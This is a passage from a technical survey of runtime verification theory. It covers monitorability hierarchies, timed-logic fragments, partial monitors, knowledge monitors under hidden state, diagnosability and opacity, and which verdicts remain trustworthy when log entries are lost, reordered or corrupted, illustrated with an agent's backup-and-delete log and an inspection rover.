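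*The Complexity of Being Monitorable* (Camerlo and Dagnino, 2026) studies how complicated the collection of all monitorable properties is when the space has countably many points. It uses descriptive set theory, which ranks collections by how many alternations of "for all" and "there exists" their definitions need. If countably many basic observations generate all the open sets, the collection is never more complicated than the level called Π⁰₃. A property A is monitorable if for every basic observation U there exists a basic observation V inside it such that all points of V are in A or all are outside it. The bound follows because this definition has three alternating quantifiers, each ranging over a countable set.

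Without a countable set of basic observations, the collection of monitorable properties can be far more complicated. Camerlo and Dagnino construct a space where it is Π¹₁-complete, so defining it requires quantifying over infinite objects such as whole sequences.

These results show that a monitorable property need not be simple. One of Camerlo and Dagnino's examples is the set of finite strings made up of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No finite automaton recognises this set, since it would have to count without limit. The set is still monitorable, because any string can be extended with "ba", after which no further events can put it in the set. The set of strings that end in b is very easy to recognise but not monitorable, because each new event can change the answer. The results do not measure the running time of an algorithm that receives a formula, and they do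 not directly cover the usual space of infinite traces, which is uncountable once a step can have two different values.

### Adding deadlines

LTL can express the order of events but not the time between them. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time intervals to the until operator, so a formula can require a response within 5 time units. An MTL monitor reads events with timestamps.

*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) identifies large monitorable fragments of MTL and of two more expressive timed logics. Under its strict definition, a formula is violation monitorable if a sound monitor can detect every violation, and satisfaction monitorable if one can detect every satisfaction. These conditions correspond to safety and co-safety in the untimed setting, so Fp ∨ Gr, which is neither, would not count as monitorable.

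For MTL, they give a rule that an engineer can check by counting negations. A formula is satisfaction monitorable if every until operator without a time limit lies under an even number of negations, and violation monitorable if every such operator lies under an odd number. The engineer must first rewrite F and G using until, with Fp as "true U p" and Gp as "¬(true U ¬p)".

Request-response shows how the rule works. Written with until, G(a → Fb) becomes

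¬(true U (a ∧ ¬(true U b))).

The outer until lies under one negation and the inner one under two, so the formula fails both tests. If the response must come within 5 time units, the inner until has a time limit, so the rule does not apply to it. Only the outer until, which lies under one negation, still counts, so the formula is violation monitorable. The monitor can report a violation as soon as 5 time units have passed without a response.

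This depends on time eventually reaching the deadline. A mathematical run can contain infinitely many events within a single time unit, and then the deadline would never arrive. Amara and colleagues exclude such runs from their monitorability proofs.

### Discard the property or stop the monitor?

Many tools accept only classically monitorable properties, usually because a monitor for any other property could reach an ugly prefix and keep using memory and processing time with no chance of a verdict. Ferrando and Cardoso (2025), in *Towards partial monitoring*, argue that the monitor can stop at that point. They add a fourth verdict, "give up", to true, false and ?. Their algorithm builds the ordinary monitor, then changes a state's output from ? to "give up" if no path from that state leads to true or false. This check takes polynomial time in the size of the monitor.

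One of their examples is a rover that inspects tanks in a nuclear facility. The rule allows low radiation readings until a high or a medium reading occurs. After a high reading, the rover must eventually move to decontamination. After a medium reading, it must inspect tanks infinitely often. The monitor behaves as follows:

| Event after any low readings | Monitor's response |
|---|---|
| high reading | outputs ? until the rover moves to decontamination, then true |
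| medium reading | gives up |
| anything else | outputs false |

A tool that accepts only classically monitorable properties would reject this rule because of the medium case, and so would miss the violations that the monitor can detect in the last row.

*Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) constructs a similar monitor in a different way. Every property P is contained in a smallest safety property, which has exactly the same bad prefixes as P, and contains a largest co-safety property, which has exactly the same good prefixes as P. Both are classically monitorable, so a tool can monitor them side by side. Once the safety monitor outputs true, the tool can no longer detect a violation of P, and once the co-safety monitor outputs false, it can no longer detect satisfaction. The tool can stop when both have happened.

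The smallest safety property that contains a ∧ GFa is a, since only the first step can produce a bad prefix. The largest co-safety property inside a ∧ GFa is empty, because a ∧ GFa has no good prefixes, so the co-safety monitor outputs false from the start. If the first step contains a, the safety monitor outputs true and the tool stops. Otherwise, it outputs false and the tool reports a violation.

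Ferrando and Cardoso's monitors can also ignore events that can no longer affect the verdict. In the rover example, once a high reading has occurred, only the move to decontamination can change the verdict, so the system need not send the monitor anything else. They tested their software on more than 10,000 randomly generated formulas. The extra processing added little to the time needed to build a monitor. On safety and co-safety formulas, ignoring irrelevant events cut the data sent to the monitor by more than half. The traces were also random, so the savings on a real system could be quite different. The test of data savings used only monitorable formulas, so it does not show how often a partial monitor for a non-monitorable property reaches a useful verdict.

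The case for partial monitors is still strong, because classical monitorability is a poor test of usefulness. An engineer learns more by asking which violations the monitor can detect. Classical monitorability includes the rule about requests and responses, although its monitor detects only consecutive requests, and excludes a ∧ GFa, although its monitor can detect a missing a at the first step. It also doesn't guarantee a verdict on any particular run. For example, GFp ∨ Fc is classically monitorable because an occurrence of c would satisfy it, but if c never occurs, the monitor outputs ? forever.

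A partial monitor cannot help with a property that is not even weakly monitorable. Many formulas in Bauer and colleagues' test have monitors that only ever output ?, so a partial monitor for them would stop before the first event. Ferrando and Cardoso found the same for the rule that the rover must inspect a certain tank infinitely often, and they recommend rewriting such a rule if a more specific one will do. Adding a deadline is often enough. For example, "inspect the tank at least once every hour" is a safety property, and its monitor can report the first missed inspection.

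## What does hiding part of the environment's state do to monitorability?

When a monitor can read every proposition in a formula, its log is a single finite trace and only the future is unknown. In the backup example, the monitor reads k and d but not b, so several finite traces can produce the same log. The definitions of good, bad and ugly prefixes therefore need a small change.

Bollig makes the verdict depend on three things: a system, which is the set of infinite runs that can occur; an observer, described by the propositions it can read; and a property φ. Let u be the sequence of observations so far. A run is compatible with u if it belongs to the system and its first steps look like u to the observer. The verdict on u is

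- true if every run compatible with u satisfies φ,
- false if every run compatible with u violates φ,
- ? otherwise.

LTL3 is the special case in which the observer reads every proposition and the system can produce every trace. When some propositions are hidden, a true or false verdict must hold for every possible future and every possible value of the hidden propositions.

Monitorability, too, now depends on the system and on what the observer can see. A property is monitorable for a given system and observer if every observation sequence the system can produce has a finite extension, which the system can also produce, on which the verdict is true or false. This is the classical definition with observations in place of traces, and the weak version again requires only one observation sequence with a definite verdict. *Monitorability under assumptions* (Henzinger and Sarac, 2020) similarly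 defines monitorability relative to an assumption about which traces can occur.

In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, an observer knows a fact if the fact holds on every run compatible with what it has observed. A definite verdict is then something the observer knows about the whole run. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) builds a logic around an operator similar to "knows", read as "determines".

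A formula that mentions a hidden proposition can still be monitorable. In one of Bollig's examples, the property is Fe, "an error eventually occurs", and the observer cannot see e. The system idles for a while and then enters one of two modes. In recovery mode, an error occurs together with a visible signal r, and r continues forever. In safe mode, the observer sees a different signal, s, and no error ever occurs. From any point the next observation could be r or s, and either one gives a definite verdict. Fe is monitorable because the system links the hidden e to these visible signals.

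### Two runs that look the same

The argument about runs 1 and 2 of the backup example holds for any system. If two runs produce the same observations at every step but only one satisfies φ, any definite verdict would be wrong about one of them, so a sound monitor must output ? forever on both.

The argument holds however much memory or computing power the monitor has, and it also applies to a person reading the log. At any moment, if two possible runs have looked the same so far but only one satisfies φ, no sound monitor can give a definite verdict yet, although later observations may distinguish them. Conversely, a ? under Bollig's definition means that such a pair exists. No other way of reading the same log could then give a sound, definite verdict without new knowledge about which runs are possible.

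### The backup example without assumptions

Runs 1 and 2 show only that the monitor cannot decide G(d → b) on one particular log. To show that it cannot decide the property on any log, we let the system contain every trace over k, d and b with at most one call per step.

If b is visible, G(d → b) is a safety property, like the log property, and therefore classically monitorable.

Suppose b is hidden, and let u be any sequence of observations. One run compatible with u has b true at every step, so it satisfies the property. To get a compatible run that violates the property, let b be false at a delete in u or, if u contains no delete, let the next step be a delete with b false. The verdict is therefore ? after every log, and the property is not even weakly monitorable. Hiding one proposition has moved the property from the safety properties to the same class as GFp.

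On a run with no deletes, the complete infinite log would show that the property holds, so the only obstacle to a verdict is that the future is unknown. If the run includes a delete, even the complete log would not be enough to determine whether the property holds.

Some formulas that mention b fare better:

| Property | b visible | b hidden |
|---|---|---|
| G(d → b) | classically monitorable | not even weakly monitorable |
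| G(d → (b ∧ O k)) | classically monitorable | weakly monitorable only |
| G(d → (b ∨ O k)) | classically monitorable | weakly monitorable only |
| G(d → O k) | classically monitorable | classically monitorable |

The second property requires both an existing backup and an earlier backup call. A delete with no earlier backup call violates it whatever the value of b, so the monitor can still output false. Once a backup call has succeeded, only the undecidable part, G(d → b), remains, and the log is ugly. The third property requires only an existing backup or an earlier backup call. It becomes permanently true if a backup call comes before any delete. If a delete comes first, the monitor can never reach a verdict.

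These results follow a rule that holds when the system does not restrict b. The verdict is true if the log is a good prefix for "φ holds whatever values b takes", and false if it is a good prefix for "φ fails whatever values b takes". For G(d → b), the first property means that no delete ever runs, which no finite log can establish. The second can never hold, because b might always be true. An engineer can often apply this rule by hand before building anything.

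### Knowledge monitors

Computing the verdict requires tracking all the compatible runs at once. There are infinitely many, but for a finite-state system a finite summary is enough. Bollig calls the machine that keeps this summary a knowledge monitor.

1. Combine the system and the formula into one automaton whose states carry a label, "satisfies φ" or "violates φ". The automaton has to guess the label early, because the truth of φ may depend on the future.
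2. Remove every state from which no accepting run continues. This eliminates guesses that have already turned out wrong.
3. Start with the set that contains only the initial state. After each observation, replace the set by all states that some step with that appearance can reach from it. This set is the belief state.
4. Accept if every state in the belief state has the label "satisfies φ". A second knowledge monitor does the same for "violates φ".

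The monitor outputs true if the first machine accepts, false if the second does, and ? if neither does.

For G(d → b), three states are enough after the start. In "kept", the run satisfies the property. In "doomed", it has not yet violated the property but will do so later. In "broken", it has already violated it. Only "kept" has the label "satisfies φ". On run 2, where the retention job removes the backup at step 2, the belief states develop like this:

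| Step | Log entry | Belief state, b hidden | Belief state, b visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | kept, doomed | kept, doomed |
| 2 | no call | kept, doomed | kept, doomed |
| 3 | d | kept, doomed, broken | broken |

When b is visible, the delete without a backup rules out "kept" and "doomed", so the verdict is false. The same delete makes the belief state larger if b is hidden. The log is then consistent with a past violation as well as a future one, and no later entry rules out either possibility.

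To decide monitorability, Bollig builds an observation automaton that accepts exactly the observation sequences the system can produce, and runs it in parallel with the two knowledge monitors. The property is monitorable if, from every reachable state of this product that corresponds to a possible observation sequence, some path leads to another such state in which one of the knowledge monitors accepts. An algorithm can always check this condition by searching the product, which is a finite graph. The backup property with b hidden fails the check because every reachable belief state contains both "kept" and "doomed".

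The subset construction, which moves from states to sets of states, is the most demanding step. An automaton with n states can have up to 2ⁿ belief states, so writing out the whole graph may take space exponential in n. An algorithm can avoid this by generating belief states only as it needs them, since each takes n bits to store. A running monitor likewise keeps only its current belief state. Since n can be exponential in the length of an LTL formula, the search may still need exponential space, which is the same upper bound as for a fully visible system.

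Hiding propositions puts more states into the sets that the LTL3 construction already uses, without requiring a new kind of machine. The automaton grows much faster when the property refers to what observers know, as in "observer 1 knows that observer 2 knows". Each level of nesting can require another subset construction, so no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the automaton's size.

### Seeing more never makes a verdict less specific

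Two observers watch the same run. The fine observer reads everything the coarse one reads, and perhaps more. After some number of steps, let C be the set of runs compatible with the coarse observer's log and F the set compatible with the fine observer's log.

Any run that matches the fine log also matches the coarse log, so F is contained in C. F is not empty, because it contains the actual run. If the coarse verdict is true, every run in C satisfies φ, so every run in F does too, and the fine verdict is also true. The same holds for false. If the coarse verdict is ?, the fine verdict can be true, false or ?. Extra visibility can therefore turn ? into a definite verdict, but it can't turn a definite verdict into ? or reverse it.

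Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, prove a version of this for systems with real-valued time. They represent an observation as a set of finite timed traces, which covers both hidden events and uncertain timestamps, and show that shrinking the set never makes the verdict less specific. The least specific verdict is ?, followed by true and false, and then by a fourth verdict, which means that no run of the assumed model fits the observations.

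One of their examples shows how a hidden event can prevent a monitor from confirming a property while still letting it detect some violations. The property requires an a within the first 10 time units and no b within the first 20, and the monitor cannot observe b. If no a has occurred by time 10, the property has failed whether or not b occurred. But if the monitor observes an a at time 0, another between times 6 and 7, and a third between times 15 and 16, then without assumptions it has no definite verdict even at time 30, because a b could have occurred before time 20. A monitor that could observe b would have reached a verdict soon after time 20 at the latest.

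The proof about C and F implies that whenever the coarse observer can reach a definite verdict on a run, the fine observer reaches the same verdict at least as early. Any increase in visibility therefore preserves weak monitorability. It also preserves strong monitorability, which requires a definite verdict on every run.

### How classical monitorability can disappear

Hiding part of the environment's state can make a classically monitorable property unmonitorable. Consider the property Fa ∨ GFp and a system that either sets a flag h at the first step or leaves it unset, and never uses h again. If the system sets the flag, a must eventually occur; otherwise, a never occurs. Another proposition, p, may be true or false at any step, and both a and p are always visible.

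Suppose h is hidden. While the observer has seen no a, the system may have set the flag, so an a could still come next and make the property true. Once an a has occurred, the verdict is true. Every observation sequence therefore has an extension with a definite verdict, so the property is classically monitorable.

Now let the observer see h. If the first step shows no flag, a can never occur and the property reduces to GFp, which no finite observation settles. That first observation is ugly, so the property is no longer classically monitorable. Yet the new monitor is better:

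| Run | Verdict with h hidden | Verdict with h visible |
|---|---|---|
| flag set, first a at step 50 | ? until step 50, then true | true from step 1 |
| flag not set | ? forever | ? forever |

On the run with the flag, the verdict comes 49 steps earlier. On the run without it, neither monitor ever reaches a verdict, but the one that sees h can stop after the first step. The classical definition requires that a verdict still be possible as far as the observer can tell. The coarse observer meets this requirement because it can't rule out that an a will occur, although the actual run will never contain one.

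This loss can occur only in a system where past events limit future ones. Suppose instead that any step can follow any other, as in the backup example without assumptions, and that a property is classically monitorable for the coarse observer. Any log of the fine observer can be reduced to what the coarse observer would have seen, and some continuation of that reduced log gives the coarse observer a definite verdict. Since the system allows every continuation, the fine observer could see a detailed version of this one after its own log and would then have the same verdict. So when nothing is known about the system, extra visibility preserves classical monitorability too.

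An engineer comparing two sets of sensors should therefore compare the verdicts a monitor gives with each set on the runs that matter, because relying on the classical monitorability label alone could lead to choosing the set that reveals less of the environment.

### Diagnosability

In the theory of discrete-event systems, a branch of control engineering, a system is diagnosable if the observer eventually learns of every occurrence of a hidden fault. This requires more than a verdict being possible. Bollig distinguishes a bounded form, in which the observer learns of the fault within a fixed number D of steps, from an unbounded form, in which it learns of the fault after some finite delay.

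Bollig uses four small systems, S1 to S4, to show the differences. The observer sees p and r but not the fault e. Each system has a fault-free run in which p holds forever, and a fault can occur once, at any step. The systems differ in what the observer sees from the fault onward. The last row of the table adds a system that can behave like either S1 or S2.

| System | What the observer sees from the fault onwards | Delay until it knows | Monitorability of Fe |
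|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | p, p, then r forever | two steps | classical |
| S2 | p forever | never knows | not even weak |
| S3 | an empty step, then p forever | none | classical |
| S4 | p for any finite number of steps, then r forever | finite but without limit | classical |
| S1 and S2 combined | either pattern | never knows on some runs | classical |

In the combined system, Fe is classically monitorable because r could always appear and reveal a fault. But some faults never produce an r, so the observer never learns of them. Monitorability requires only that a verdict stay possible. An operator who needs to hear about each lost backup needs a diagnosable system, in which the observer is guaranteed to find every fault.

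Diagnosability, even in the unbounded form, does imply that Fe is classically monitorable. Suppose a diagnosable system has produced some observation sequence. If a compatible run contains a fault at any time, past or future, an observer following that run eventually detects it, and the verdict on Fe becomes true. If no compatible run contains a fault, the verdict is already false. A definite verdict is possible in both cases, as classical monitorability requires.

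Even in a diagnosable system, the monitor for Fe may never give a verdict. On the fault-free run of S1 it outputs ? forever, because a fault could still occur later. A diagnoser is more useful on that run because it can report that earlier steps were fault-free. If it has seen only p for three steps, it can rule out a fault at step 1, which would have shown r at step 3. Bollig proves that, for a single observer, faults become known within D steps exactly when, at any point in a fault-free run, the observer knows that the run was fault-free up to D steps earlier.

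When several observers do not share their logs, one of the two guarantees can hold without the other. In one of Bollig's examples, a fault sends a signal to either observer 1 or observer 2. Whoever receives it knows that a fault has occurred, so one of them always detects the fault. But neither can rule out a fault, since the signal may have gone to the other.

S3 depends on an easily overlooked feature of the log. The fault shows up only as an empty step, at which neither p nor r holds. An observer who counts steps notices it immediately. If the log simply omits empty steps, every run of S3 looks like an unbroken series of p's, and the system is no longer diagnosable. A plain list of tool calls omits them in just this way. (One passage in the lecture notes states that immediate detection fails in all four systems, but S3 is an exception, as the notes' own later classification confirms.)

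The delay in S4 is unlimited because r must eventually follow a fault but has no deadline. Bollig notes that in a finite-state system with no such "eventually" rule, the bounded and unbounded forms coincide. If a faulty run and a fault-free run can look alike for long enough, the pair of states they occupy must repeat. The system could then repeat that loop forever without the observer ever detecting the fault.

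A similar comparison of pairs makes diagnosability easy to check. Detection within D steps fails exactly when a run with a fault looks the same, up to D steps after the fault, as a run that is still fault-free. An algorithm can search for such a pair by running two copies of the system in lockstep, always choosing steps that look the same. A system with n states has only n² pairs to examine, plus a counter for the delay, so the search takes time polynomial in the size of the system and the value of D. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) describes another test, which tracks belief states and looks for a loop in which the system is faulty but the belief state still contains a fault-free state. That test may need exponentially many belief states, which the two-copy search avoids.

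For the world property in the backup example, we can treat a delete without a backup as the fault. With no assumptions about the environment, the system resembles S2, because the fault never affects the log. It would be closer to S1 if the fault were always soon followed by a failed restore that appeared in the log.

### Opacity

Opacity describes the same situation from the point of view of someone who wants to keep a secret. A system is opaque if the observer never knows that the secret event has occurred. S2 is opaque with respect to e. The backup example is opaque with respect to a delete without a backup, because a run with b true throughout is always consistent with the log. Opacity would help a hospital hide which patient records its staff have opened, but it prevents a monitor from ever detecting a violation.

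A system that is not diagnosable is not necessarily opaque. The observer finds every fault in a diagnosable system and none in an opaque one. The combination of S1 and S2 is neither, because the observer can detect some faults from the log but not others. This form of opacity lets the observer learn that the secret has not occurred, but a stricter, two-sided version forbids that too.

Checking opacity is harder than checking diagnosability. A single pair of runs can show that a system is not diagnosable. To show that a system is not opaque, an algorithm must find a log for which all compatible runs contain the secret, and this requires belief states. Bollig shows that checking opacity is PSPACE-complete. The algorithm needs only polynomial space because it can generate belief states one at a time.

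The hardness proof starts from a PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a nondeterministic finite automaton accepts every word. Bollig builds a system that can either perform the secret action and then output any word, or perform an ordinary action that looks the same and then output a word the automaton accepts. A visible marker ends the word. If the automaton accepts every word, each secret run looks the same as some ordinary run, so the system is opaque. If the automaton rejects some word, an observer who sees that word followed by the marker knows that the secret action took place.

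Balun and Masopust (2019), in *On Opacity Verification for Discrete-Event Systems*, show that checking opacity stays hard even for automata with no cycles and for automata whose only cycles are loops from a state to itself. The problem gets harder when a system is described as a collection of interacting modules, because a short description can then stand for a very large automaton. According to *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (2017), checking opacity is EXPSPACE-complete for these modular systems. An agent's environment, with its databases, schedulers and outside services, is naturally modular in this sense.

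### More informative kinds of "unknown"

A monitor's ? output doesn't show whether the verdict depends on future events or on something the monitor has already missed. In *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, Ferrando and Malvone split the ? verdict to help distinguish these cases. They start from the common mistake of treating an absent proposition as false, which also makes a naive check of G(d → b) report a violation at every delete.

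Their method replaces each proposition p with two, "p is true" and "p is false". If neither appears at a step, the value of p is unknown at that step. Values are missing when the monitor can't tell certain propositions apart, because a group of such propositions receives a value only at steps where all its members have the same truth value.

A formula can now be true, false or undefined on a trace, and the monitor works out which of these results are still possible. It uses three automata, one more than the standard construction. The extra automaton recognises traces that can still end up undefined.

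| Verdict | Results that are still possible |
|---|---|
| true | true |
| false | false |
| undefined | undefined |
| unknown, but never false | true, undefined |
| unknown, but never true | false, undefined |
| unknown | true, false, undefined |

"Never true" here means that the monitor will never be able to confirm the property. The run itself may still satisfy it.

Ferrando and Malvone test the idea on a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. Its sensor sometimes confuses gamma radiation with two other kinds, and its camera sometimes confuses a cut in a barrel with a rust stain. One rule forbids the rover from returning for decontamination unless it has found gamma radiation. In the example run, the rover finds gamma radiation and correctly returns, but the monitor does not receive a clear reading. A standard monitor falsely reports a violation, while the new monitor outputs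 "unknown, but never true".

The opposite error occurs with a property that is true once the rover has inspected a barrel, found no cut and moved on to the next. The barrel in the example does have a cut, but the monitor can't distinguish it from rust. The standard monitor outputs true, and the rover's controller might carry on as if the barrel were sound. The new verdict is "unknown, but never false", which could prompt the controller to take another picture.

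For G(d → b), the method gives "unknown" until the first delete at which the value of b is missing. From then on it gives "unknown, but never true", because the monitor can no longer confirm that every delete had a backup. It could still output false if the monitor observes a later delete with no backup. Someone reviewing an agent's log can use the change in verdict to find the exact call that made confirmation impossible.

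Ferrando and Malvone prove that their new monitor's definite verdicts are sound, meaning that whenever it outputs true or false, a monitor with full information would output the same. But it can miss verdicts that Bollig's definition would give, because it computes the value of a formula from the values of its parts. If the value of c is unknown, it leaves "c or not c" undefined, even though the formula holds on every compatible run. A less trivial example is a camera that confuses a cut, c, with a stain, s. The pair has no value exactly when one is present and the other is not. At such a step "c or s" must be true, and a monitor that checked all compatible runs would evaluate it as true, but theirs leaves it undefined.

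## Which verdicts can be trusted when log entries are lost, reordered or altered?

A log entry is lost when the system records an event but the record never reaches the monitor. The source may still have a copy, and the surrounding entries may show that one is missing. Resending the log would not add a hidden fact, such as b in the backup example, because the system never recorded it.

Researchers also use different mathematics for hidden facts and lost entries. They model hidden facts with an observation function, which assigns exactly one log to each run. An unreliable channel can turn the same run into many logs, so they model it with a relation that pairs each trace sent with every trace the monitor might receive.

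### Four mutations

Kauffman and colleagues call such a relation a mutation and define four basic ones. Each changes a finite trace in one place.

| Mutation | Change | Example: sent → received |
|---|---|---|
| loss | removes one step | k, d → d |
| corruption | replaces one step with any other | k, d → d, d |
| stutter | repeats one step immediately | k, d → k, k, d |
| reordering | swaps two neighbouring steps | k, d → d, k |

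All four kinds of mutation happen in practice. For example, data from a Mars rover can reach Earth out of order, and a debugging port can drop entries during a burst of events. A channel may cause the same mutation many times or combine several. The monitor has a description of the possible mutations but receives no indication of whether or where one has occurred.

If a channel can cause unlimited loss, corruption and stutter, the log is worthless as evidence. Ferguson and colleagues prove that these three mutations can together turn any non-empty trace into any other. They also show that an earlier theorem to this effect, by Kauffman and colleagues, is false as printed.

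### Immunity and trustworthy verdicts

A property is immune to a mutation if its LTL3 verdict (true, false or ?) is always the same on the received trace as on the sent trace. To be monitorable over a channel, a property must be immune to the channel's mutations and monitorable when every event arrives. Immunity alone is not enough. GFa is immune to all four mutations but is not monitorable, because its verdict is always ?.

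The property Fa means "a eventually holds". It is immune to reordering, because reordering may move a to a different place in the trace but can't remove it. (The monitor may output true a little later than it otherwise would, but the definition allows this delay.) Fa is not immune to loss. If the system sends a step with a and then a step without it, and the first is lost, the verdict is ? instead of true.

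A monitor for Fa is useful even on a channel that loses entries. If it outputs true, it has received a step with a, and loss can't create such a step. Kauffman and colleagues call a verdict trustworthy for a property and a mutation if, whenever the received trace has that verdict, the sent trace has it too. For Fa under loss, true is trustworthy, but ? is not, because a lost entry may have contained a. A property is immune exactly when all three verdicts are trustworthy.

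### One mutation does as much harm as many

Kauffman and colleagues prove that a property immune to one occurrence of a mutation is immune to any number of them. If losing three entries changes the verdict, then removing those entries one at a time must change it at one of the three removals. The traces just before and after that removal differ by a single lost entry, so the property was not immune to a single loss either. The same argument works for trustworthy verdicts.

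A logger that drops at most one entry per run therefore gives no better guarantee, in this sense, than one that drops thousands. But the argument applies only if the system can produce every sequence of steps. If an agent always makes two backups before it deletes anything, lost entries can cause a false alarm on G(d → O k) only if they include both backups.

### Which properties keep their verdicts?

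**Loss.** True is trustworthy exactly when inserting a step anywhere into a good prefix always gives another good prefix. For false, the same must hold for bad prefixes. Kauffman and colleagues give two simpler conditions:

- A property is tolerant if inserting any finite sequence into a satisfying trace leaves it satisfying. True is then trustworthy.
- A property is permissive if inserting any finite sequence into a violating trace leaves it violating. False is then trustworthy.

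Kauffman and colleagues state that a true verdict can be trusted only for tolerant properties, but Ferguson and colleagues show that this is wrong. Their counterexample is Gp, for which a true verdict can be trusted only because the monitor never outputs one. Fp ∨ Gr is a more useful counterexample. It is not tolerant, because a trace where r always holds and p never does satisfies it, but inserting a step with neither p nor r produces a violation. Its monitor outputs true only after receiving a p, and that p must have been in the sent trace, so the sent trace also satisfies the property.

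If corruption can change any log entry into any other, no definite verdict can be trusted unless the property is trivial. Suppose the verdict true could be trusted on some received trace of n steps. Then every trace of n steps would have the verdict true, because corruption can turn any of them into the received one, and the property would hold on every run.

A property is immune to **stutter** if repeating a step never changes whether a trace satisfies it. Every formula without the operator X is immune. Xp, which requires p to hold at the second step, is not, because repeating the first step pushes the original second step back to third.

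A property is immune to reordering exactly when its verdict depends only on how often each kind of step occurs. Kauffman and colleagues allow only properties that depend on whether certain steps occur at all. This is too strict, because it excludes "p holds at two or more steps", which is also immune since reordering steps never changes how often p holds.

Kauffman and colleagues group their results by Havelund and Peled's nine combinations of "always", "sometimes" and "never". The table below does the same, with one property for each combination, and lists the definite verdicts that are both possible and trustworthy. Under corruption, every entry would be "none".

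| Property | Loss | Stutter | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xp | none | none | none |
| Gp | false | false | false |
| G(d → O k) and ¬d U k | none | true, false | none |
| Fp | true | true | true |
| Fp ∨ Gr | true | true | true |
| a ∧ GFa | none | false | none |
| (p ∨ GFp) ∧ Xq | none | none | none |
| GFp | none | none | none |

The combination alone doesn't determine which verdicts can be trusted. G(p → Xq) is in the same class as Gp, since every violation has a bad prefix and no good prefix exists. But if the monitor receives a step with p followed by one without q, a step with q may have been lost in between, so a verdict of false can't be trusted.

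When log entries can be lost, neither verdict on the property G(d → O k) can be trusted. If the monitor receives only the delete entry d, the backup entry k may have been lost, and the verdict false would then be a false alarm. If it receives only k, an earlier delete may have been lost, and the verdict true would then be wrong. Reordering can cause the same two errors.

A more precise description of the channel can help identify trustworthy verdicts. Kauffman and colleagues suggest defining custom mutations, such as one for a protocol that guarantees delivery only of high-priority messages. If the logger may drop delete entries but never backup entries, a delete that arrives with no backup before it really had none, so a verdict of false is trustworthy. If the logger may drop backup entries but never delete entries, a verdict of true is trustworthy instead.

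*Monitorability Over Unreliable Channels* (2019) introduced an algorithm that tests whether a deterministic automaton is immune to a given mutation, including a custom one. The algorithm runs the sent and received versions of short traces through the automaton in parallel and groups the states they reach, which must be equivalent if the automaton is immune. If a group contains both an accepting and a non-accepting state, the automaton is not immune. To test a property, the engineer runs the algorithm on both automata of its LTL3 monitor.

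Many common properties keep useful verdicts despite loss. Kauffman and colleagues examined the whole-run properties in a survey of specification patterns by Dwyer and colleagues. About 37% were simple ones such as "p never holds" or "p eventually holds", whose definite verdicts are trustworthy under loss. Most of the rest were precedence properties like G(d → O k), which tolerate only stutter, and request-response properties, which never produce a definite verdict.

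### What EDMon adds

Ferguson and colleagues' logic is called EDMon, for epistemic, dynamic and monitorability. It extends LTL with operators for what a finite trace determines, for further observations and for mutations. D A means that the trace sent so far guarantees A, whatever happens next. For a mutation μ, the formula [μ⁻]A means that A holds for every trace that μ could have turned into the present one. True is then trustworthy for A under μ exactly when this formula is valid:

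D A → [μ⁻] D A

In words, if the received trace settles A as true, so does every trace that the system might have sent. Replacing A with ¬A gives the condition for a false verdict. Because the definitions are written as formulas, Ferguson and colleagues can derive several of the earlier theorems from a short list of axioms.

EDMon also suggests monitoring a different formula from the one of interest. A formula B is a surrogate for A if receiving a trace that satisfies B guarantees that the sent trace satisfied A. The best surrogate is the weakest one, because it detects A most often.

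Ferguson and colleagues prove that when the channel corrupts at most l steps, the weakest surrogate for "p holds at k or more steps" is "p holds at k + l or more steps". For example, if at most two log entries are wrong, three entries that report a successful backup guarantee at least one real backup. This is consistent with the result that no definite verdict survives corruption, because that result concerns a monitor that checks the same formula on the received trace as on the sent one. Here the monitor checks a stricter formula and knows a limit on the number of errors.

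### Marked gaps and second copies

Kauffman and colleagues assume that the log does not show where entries are missing. They contrast this with work in which the log marks the gaps, including work by Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister, who ask for which properties restoring the lost information cannot change the verdict.

Marks make a large difference to G(d → O k). Let "gap" stand for one missing entry that could have been anything. A monitor can try every possible entry in place of the gap and output a definite verdict if every entry leads to that verdict.

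| Log | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| k, gap, d | true | a backup came first, whatever is missing |
| d, gap, k | false | a delete came first, whatever is missing |
| gap, k, d | ? | the missing entry may have been a delete |
| gap, d | ? | the missing entry may have been a backup |

None of these verdicts could be trusted without the marks. The only cases where the monitor still cannot give a trustworthy verdict are those where the gap comes before the first recorded call.

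If the source numbers its entries, the monitor can create the marks itself and put late entries back in order, so reordering only causes a delay. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu developed monitoring methods for systems with failures and for data streams that arrive out of order. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) describe such work as evaluating properties on unreliable observations. They study the earlier step of how a monitor can establish that its evidence is complete.

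A second copy of the log can also help. If two copies disagree about whether a delete occurred, and each copy can only lose entries, the copy that contains the delete is right. Ferguson and colleagues prove a less obvious result for two channels with different faults. Suppose one channel may swap a single pair of neighbouring entries and the other may alter a single entry, and both deliver "backup, delete, close". Neither copy alone shows that the backup came before the delete:

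- On the first channel, the agent might have sent "delete, backup, close".
- On the second, the first entry might have been something other than a backup.

Together, the two channels show it. If the true order had been "delete, backup, close", the second channel would have had to alter two entries, but each channel can make at most one error. The last entry remains uncertain because either channel could have made its error there.

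### Why absence needs a complete log

Kekatos and colleagues study monitors that gather events from several sources, called nodes. An adversary may drop, delay or reorder messages, or silence a node, but cannot forge or change an event. Each event carries its node's name, a sequence number and a timestamp, so the evidence is a set of events, and the order in which they arrive doesn't matter.

A property is monotone-witness if there is a collection of finite "witness sets" of events such that the property holds exactly when the trace contains all of at least one set. Once the property holds, further events can never undo it. "A delete occurred" and "at least three agents each deleted a database within the same hour" are both monotone-witness. In Kekatos and colleagues' work, the property describes an incident, so the monitor raises an alarm when it holds. The monitor can safely report an incident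 as soon as it has received a full witness set, even if it is missing other events.

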